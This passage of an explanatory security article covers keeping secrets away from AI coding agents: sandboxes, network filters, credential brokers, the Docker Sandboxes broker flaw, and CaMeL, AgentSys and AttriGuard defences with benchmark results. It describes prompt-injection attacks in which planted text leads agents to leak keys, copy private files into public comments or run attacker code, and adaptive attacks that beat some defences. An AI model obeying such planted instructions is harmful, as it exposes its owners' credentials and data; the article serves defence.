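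The most important of these is the project folder. The agent may still be able to read a key file there, so this kind of isolation protects SSH keys in the home directory much better than a .env file next to the code. In direct mode, the agent also edits the owner's actual files, including scripts that run automatically outside the sandbox when a developer later builds or saves the project. Docker warns that one kind, Git hooks, does not appear in the usual list of changes. Owners can instead give the agent a private copy of the project, but then somebody has to review its changes and bring them into the original.

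Sandboxes other than Docker's share this weakness. Pillar Security found ways to escape the sandboxes of four coding agents by writing files inside the sandbox that programs outside later trusted, according to @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃*. The isolation itself can also fail. On 15 September 2026, Docker announced a critical flaw, CVE-2026-77179, that let malicious code in a sandbox on a Mac read and change any file the user's account could, according to The Hacker News' *Docker*.

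Isolation controls the third step of an attack, reading the secret. Controlling the fourth step, sending the secret out, requires limiting network connections. Docker Sandboxes blocks all destinations by default and sends permitted traffic through a proxy, a program on the owner's computer that forwards requests and can refuse them. Such a filter has to cover every kind of traffic, but MITRE's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) records a flaw in Docker Sandboxes versions before 0.33.0 that let one kind through unfiltered.

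Even a filter that works perfectly lets the agent reach every site on its list. Docker cautions that its default list contains broad entries, one of which covers many Google services besides Google's AI models. If an attacker can read data from any of those services, the return channel is still open. Claude Code's blanket approval of Hugging Face caused the same problem. A shorter list is safer, but the agent then can't read documentation or install packages from sites the owner forgot, and developers tend to add entries whenever something fails. @IT relays Docker's advice that blocking by default with a long list of exceptions is closer to allowing by default than it looks.

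### How a broker adds a key that the model never sees

Moving a key out of the agent's reach is easy if the agent doesn't need it. Often it does need the access that the key provides. A credential broker separates the two: the agent asks for an action, and a program outside the agent adds the key. Docker's *Manage credentials* and Lens' *Credential Bindings*, the documentation of another sandbox product, describe similar sequences, which work roughly like this:

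1. The owner stores the real key outside the sandbox and approves the service and the network destinations that may receive it.
2. The agent gets a placeholder, or just the name of the connection. The placeholder has no value to a thief.
3. The agent sends an ordinary request to the service, and the broker intercepts it.
4. The broker compares the destination with the owner's approved list and refuses the request if it isn't there.
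5. Web requests are normally encrypted, so the broker ends the encrypted connection itself, using a certificate that the sandbox trusts. It can then read the request and change it.
6. The broker writes the real key into the request's header, the part that carries login details, and forwards the request to the service over a new encrypted connection.
7. The service's answer goes back to the agent, which continues its task.

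A planted instruction can still make the agent print everything it can read, but that doesn't include the key. This protection doesn't depend on how well the model resists the attacker. It also works for the model's own API key, which leaked in several of the attacks on repository workflows.

The broker protects only the keys it manages. If a service returns a new token, the agent sees it unless the broker removes it. The broker is also an attractive target because it holds all the keys in one place and can read traffic that would otherwise be encrypted.

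### The vault experiments

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested Corvic Security Vault, a broker made by their employer, Corvic AI. Code that the agent runs in a sandbox receives the names of connectors, each representing one outside service. The vault keeps the credential and attaches it only to requests for the connector's own address.

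On 27 September 2026, they ran two experiments inside the sandbox, each with a single connector. They decided beforehand what a secure outcome would be for each check, and all 16 checks had that outcome:

- An authenticated request to GitHub succeeded, although the code that sent it contained no credential.
- None of the sandbox's 20 environment variables appeared to contain a secret, and none of 12 common locations for credential files existed.
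- Three test websites that send back whatever they receive showed no credential in the requests that reached them.
- OpenAI's service rejected a request for lack of a key, even while the GitHub connector was attached.
- The internal addresses where cloud computers can often obtain credentials did not respond.

The successful request to GitHub in the second experiment shows that the broker worked, since the other results would look the same in a sandbox with no working broker. The first experiment lacked this evidence. Its connector, for an economic data service, put the key in a header, but the service expected it elsewhere in the request, so the request failed, though nothing leaked. Kenney and colleagues report this as a negative result because keeping keys in one place doesn't ensure that the connections are set up correctly.

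The product's maker chose the sixteen checks, which can show that the design works as intended in one configuration. They do not measure an attack success rate, because they were fixed and the experiments included no planted instructions. The checks also looked for secrets in familiar formats and places, so they could have missed an unusual one. Kenney and colleagues did not test what happens if a service redirects a request or an attacker takes over an approved destination. They say the most valuable next step would be to run an established prompt-injection benchmark against a vault.

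### Misusing access without stealing the key

Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats before and after adding the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4. For indirect prompt injection it fell from 25 to 12, and for a connector with too many permissions only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' own judgements, not measurements, but the order of the reductions makes sense because a vault changes who holds a token without changing its permissions.

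A deceived agent can therefore misuse access it can't steal. Suppose an agent with GitHub access through a broker reads a planted instruction in a public issue. It could open a private repository and copy a file into a public comment. If the file contains a database password, the attacker has stolen a credential, although the GitHub token never left the broker. SSH keys raise a similar problem in Docker Sandboxes, where the agent can have the owner's computer sign a login with a key the agent can't read. @IT describes such a key as one an attacker can't take but can borrow while the agent is running.

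Borrowing a key is still much better for the owner than theft. A thief can use a copied key from any computer until somebody revokes it, while an attacker who borrows the key can use it only through the running agent. Each borrowed use also passes through a program where the owner can apply rules and keep a log.

Kenney and colleagues recommend that software outside the model check each request's destination, type of action, exact resource and volume, and the user's own rights. For example, this software could let an agent that sorts issues add a label to the issue that started the job and do nothing else, even if the agent's token could edit every issue in the repository. This would have stopped the PromptPwnd attack, in which the agent published secrets by editing an issue.

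Somebody has to write such rules for every service and update them when the service changes. These rules are also much less useful when the agent's job is to write free text. A rule that permits comments can limit how many the agent posts and where, but it can't reliably detect a password in them.

### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

In November 2026, a flaw in Docker Sandboxes (CVE-2026-136998) showed the danger of a broker that stops checking where it sends a key. The flaw involved agent kits, which are packages that set up an agent in the sandbox. Docker's *Credentials* explains that the kit specifies which outgoing traffic should receive a credential and which header the broker should write, while the owner supplies the key.

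When an owner approved a kit, Docker recorded the addresses that could receive the key. According to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, later runs checked only whether the owner had approved the service, such as Anthropic or GitHub, and no longer checked the address. If *D*(*k*) is the set of destinations approved for key *k*, the broker should add *k* to a request for destination *d* only if

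*d* ∈ *D*(*k*).

The flawed versions skipped this test. A kit's author, or someone who had taken over the author's account, could publish an update that named a different server. The broker would then send the real key there without asking the owner again.

The flaw affected versions from 0.43.0 up to but not including 0.55.0, in 13 built-in services that shared the same code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and Google. Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found it and demonstrated it with a test Anthropic credential. Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0, released on 30 November 2026. That version enforces approved destinations separately for API keys and OAuth credentials, and treats an approval without a destination as missing. PCQuest reports that the published findings do not confirm widespread exploitation.

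This leak did not require deceiving a model, so under the three conditions it is an ordinary software flaw. It is still relevant to broker design because the key leaked even though the sandbox worked. The key never entered the virtual machine and nothing escaped from it, but the broker, which ran outside the sandbox, sent the key out.

The approval also covered something that could change later, as a trusted project folder or a tool description can. The connector's own address stayed the same in the vault experiments, so their checks would not have found this kind of flaw. A broker's developers should test that changing a destination after approval leads to a refusal or a new request to the owner.

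### Separate jobs for untrusted text and for secrets

A workflow can also keep the attacker's text away from the agent that has valuable access. One job reads the outsider's issue but holds no credentials that can change anything. A second job holds the token, never reads the issue, and accepts only a fixed-form result from the first job, such as one label from a list of eight.

A choice among eight labels carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, which is too little to contain an instruction, so the worst an attacker can cause is a wrong label. A free-text summary of 1,000 characters could easily contain an instruction, and GitHub's flawed template for summarising issues passed on this kind of text.

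The separation fails if the jobs share anything else, such as the cache that Cline's jobs shared. The second job also has to check every value it receives, including issue numbers, which Google's example workflow did not check.

This arrangement suits sorting and labelling, where the answer is short. It is much less suitable for an agent that has to understand a bug report, write a fix and publish it, because the result is a long text. Either a person has to review that text before a job with credentials uses it, or the owner has to accept some risk.

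### Tracking untrusted data inside the agent

Three research designs apply the same idea within a single task. They let the agent use outside text as information but limit how that text can influence its actions.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is the strictest of these designs. One model plans the tool calls from the user's request alone, before either model reads outside text. A second model, which has no tools, reads the outside text and extracts the values needed for those calls. Software tracks these values through the plan and checks each tool call against a policy. A planted instruction therefore can't add a step to the plan, but the agent also can't change its approach after reading something unexpected in legitimate text.

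AgentSys is more flexible. Before calling a tool, its main agent specifies what information it needs, such as a list of names and email addresses. A temporary worker agent reads the tool's raw output and returns only that information. If the worker tries to do something with lasting effects, such as sending a message, a separate model checks the action against the user's request without seeing the tool's output. If that model rejects the action, the software removes any text that looks like an instruction from the output and the worker tries again, up to a fixed limit.

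Most of the benefit comes from keeping raw text out of the main agent's context. The attack success rate was 2.19% when Wen and colleagues kept this separation but removed the checking and cleaning steps, and 8.62% when they did the reverse. Cleaning every tool result before a worker read it reduced the rate to 0.18%, but the agent completed only about 51% of its ordinary tasks because the cleaning also removed useful information.

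The software checks that the worker's answer to the main agent has valid syntax, but it doesn't enforce the requested fields, and a name field can contain any text. This is a weaker check than the paper's phrase "schema-validated" suggests. When Wen and colleagues tested attacks aimed at this return channel, the success rate rose from 0.78% to 2.06% overall, and to 6.94% in the banking tasks.

#### AttriGuard's second run

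AttriGuard leaves the agent's design alone and asks whether each tool call depends on orders in the outside text. He and colleagues define the control effect of that text on a call *c* at step *t* as

CEₜ(*c*) = log *p*ₜ(*c*) − log *p*ₜ⁽⁰⁾(*c*).

Here *p*ₜ(*c*) is the probability that the agent makes the call after reading the original text, and *p*ₜ⁽⁰⁾(*c*) is the probability that it would make the call after reading a hypothetical version that gives the same facts but can't steer the agent. If a planted instruction raises the chance of an upload from 0.6% to 60%, the upload's control effect is ln 100 ≈ 4.6. If the user's request already made a call likely, that call's control effect is near zero.

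Commercial models don't usually reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard uses a substitute:

1. The agent proposes a tool call.
2. Another model rewrites the outside text, turning structured data into prose and orders into statements about what the text contains.
3. The software shows the agent the same history of actions with the rewritten text and asks for the next action again.
4. If the agent proposes an equivalent call, the harness runs the original one. Otherwise it blocks the call and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

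The original run still uses the full text, so the rewriting doesn't damage details that a legitimate call needs. He et al. found that an agent working only from rewritten text completed noticeably fewer tasks.

#### Measured security and lost usefulness

Each team tested its own design and CaMeL on AgentDojo. The first two rows come from Wen and colleagues, and the rest come from He and colleagues, who averaged their results across four kinds of attack. Each cell shows the result without a defence, then with it.

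| Design and model | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks completed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, GPT-4o mini | 30.66% → 0% | 63.54% → 29.97% | 7.4 times the text processed |
| AgentSys, GPT-4o mini | 30.66% → 0.78% | 63.54% → 64.36% | 4.0 times the text processed |
| CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.89% → 0% | 57.61% → 38.04% | 11 s → 165 s per task |
| AttriGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.89% → 0% | 57.61% → 67.39% | 11 s → 32 s per task |
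| CaMeL, Llama 3.3 70B | 15.48% → 0% | 59.78% → 36.96% | 14 s → 105 s per task |
| AttriGuard, Llama 3.3 70B | 15.48% → 0% | 59.78% → 54.35% | 14 s → 41 s per task |

CaMeL stopped every attack but reduced the number of tasks the agent completed successfully by between about a third and just over half. Developers of competing defences measured this on fairly weak models, and the reduction might be smaller with a stronger planner. AttriGuard's gain with Gemini was nine tasks out of 92 and could be partly due to chance. He et al. also removed 62 of 944 attack cases before testing, mainly because the user had authorised the outside text to decide the action or because the attack needed no tool.

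The zeros for AttriGuard come from stored attacks. He and colleagues then gave an automated attacker 200 tries at each of 61 cases, with full knowledge of the defence and its decisions. The attacker succeeded in four cases with Gemini (about 7%) and six with Llama (about 10%). The 95% Wilson interval for the lower figure is roughly 3% to 16%. The attack success rate against another defence, MELON, rose from 0% with stored attacks to 82% in the same test with Gemini. AttriGuard resisted these attacks much better, but it still relies on a model's behaviour, and He and colleagues acknowledge that it offers no proof of security. They did not include CaMeL or AgentSys in this test.

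A broker protects credentials with a stronger guarantee than AgentSys or AttriGuard, because no prompt can make an agent reveal a key it does not have. The three designs help prevent the agent from misusing access it is permitted, which a broker does not address. AgentDojo uses simulated services, so its results provide little evidence about coding agents, which can use a shell to start a program that no model has read.

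### Approval for a few important actions

A person can stop a theft at almost any step, provided that the approval prompt shows what will happen and approval fatigue hasn't set in. A flaw in Cursor's handling of built-in shell commands, fixed in version 2.3, shows that even an accurate prompt may not be enough. According to Docker, an attacker's text could make the agent change a setting without the developer seeing it. If the developer then approved an ordinary, harmless command, the changed setting would cause that command to run the attacker's code.

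It is therefore better to ask people to approve outcomes than individual commands. Kenney and colleagues would require approval for actions such as deleting data, publishing something outside the company, exporting data in bulk or changing permissions. People would get far fewer approval requests this way. A broker is a good place to add this check because it receives the actual request and destination, after any hidden change inside the sandbox. A nightly job would still stop at the first approval request, so owners of unattended agents have to choose between waiting for a person and leaving such actions out of the job.

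### After a suspected leak

An owner who suspects a leak should revoke the credential first and investigate afterwards. The bots in the Stony Brook study usually tried AWS keys within a minute, so waiting for proof gives a thief time to use the key. Revoking a key can interrupt the programs that use it, but for a key with wide access, a short outage usually does less harm than a theft. The owner should then confirm that the old key no longer works. Cline deleted the wrong token and learned of the mistake only after somebody published a tampered release.

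If the secret was a session cookie, the owner needs to end all of the account's sessions, because changing the password may not end them. The owner should also revoke any other secret the agent could read during the same agent session, because the agent's log may not show everything read by a program it started.

Where possible, the replacement key should have fewer permissions and expire sooner. It should be stored in a broker or somewhere else the agent can't reach. Before the agent gets access again, somebody has to find and remove the planted text, which may be in an instruction file, a skill, the agent's settings or its long-term memory. Otherwise the new key could leak in the same way. For the Docker Sandboxes flaw, PCQuest advises owners to install version 0.55.0 or later, review the permissions of third-party kits and replace any keys that might have leaked.

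The agent's log can show what it read and which tools it called, so the owner should save it before deleting the session. The service's records of logins, requests, charges and code changes show what a thief later did with a copied key, which the agent's log does not. The service's records were also important for the Docker flaw because, as IT之家 reports, Docker's log showed only a permitted connection and did not record that the broker had added a key.

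The review should start at the earliest time the secret could have leaked and look for anything the thief created, such as new tokens, SSH keys or user accounts, since these can keep working after the original key stops working. It should continue for at least several weeks, because in the Stony Brook study about a month passed before someone emptied the account behind one of the OpenAI keys.
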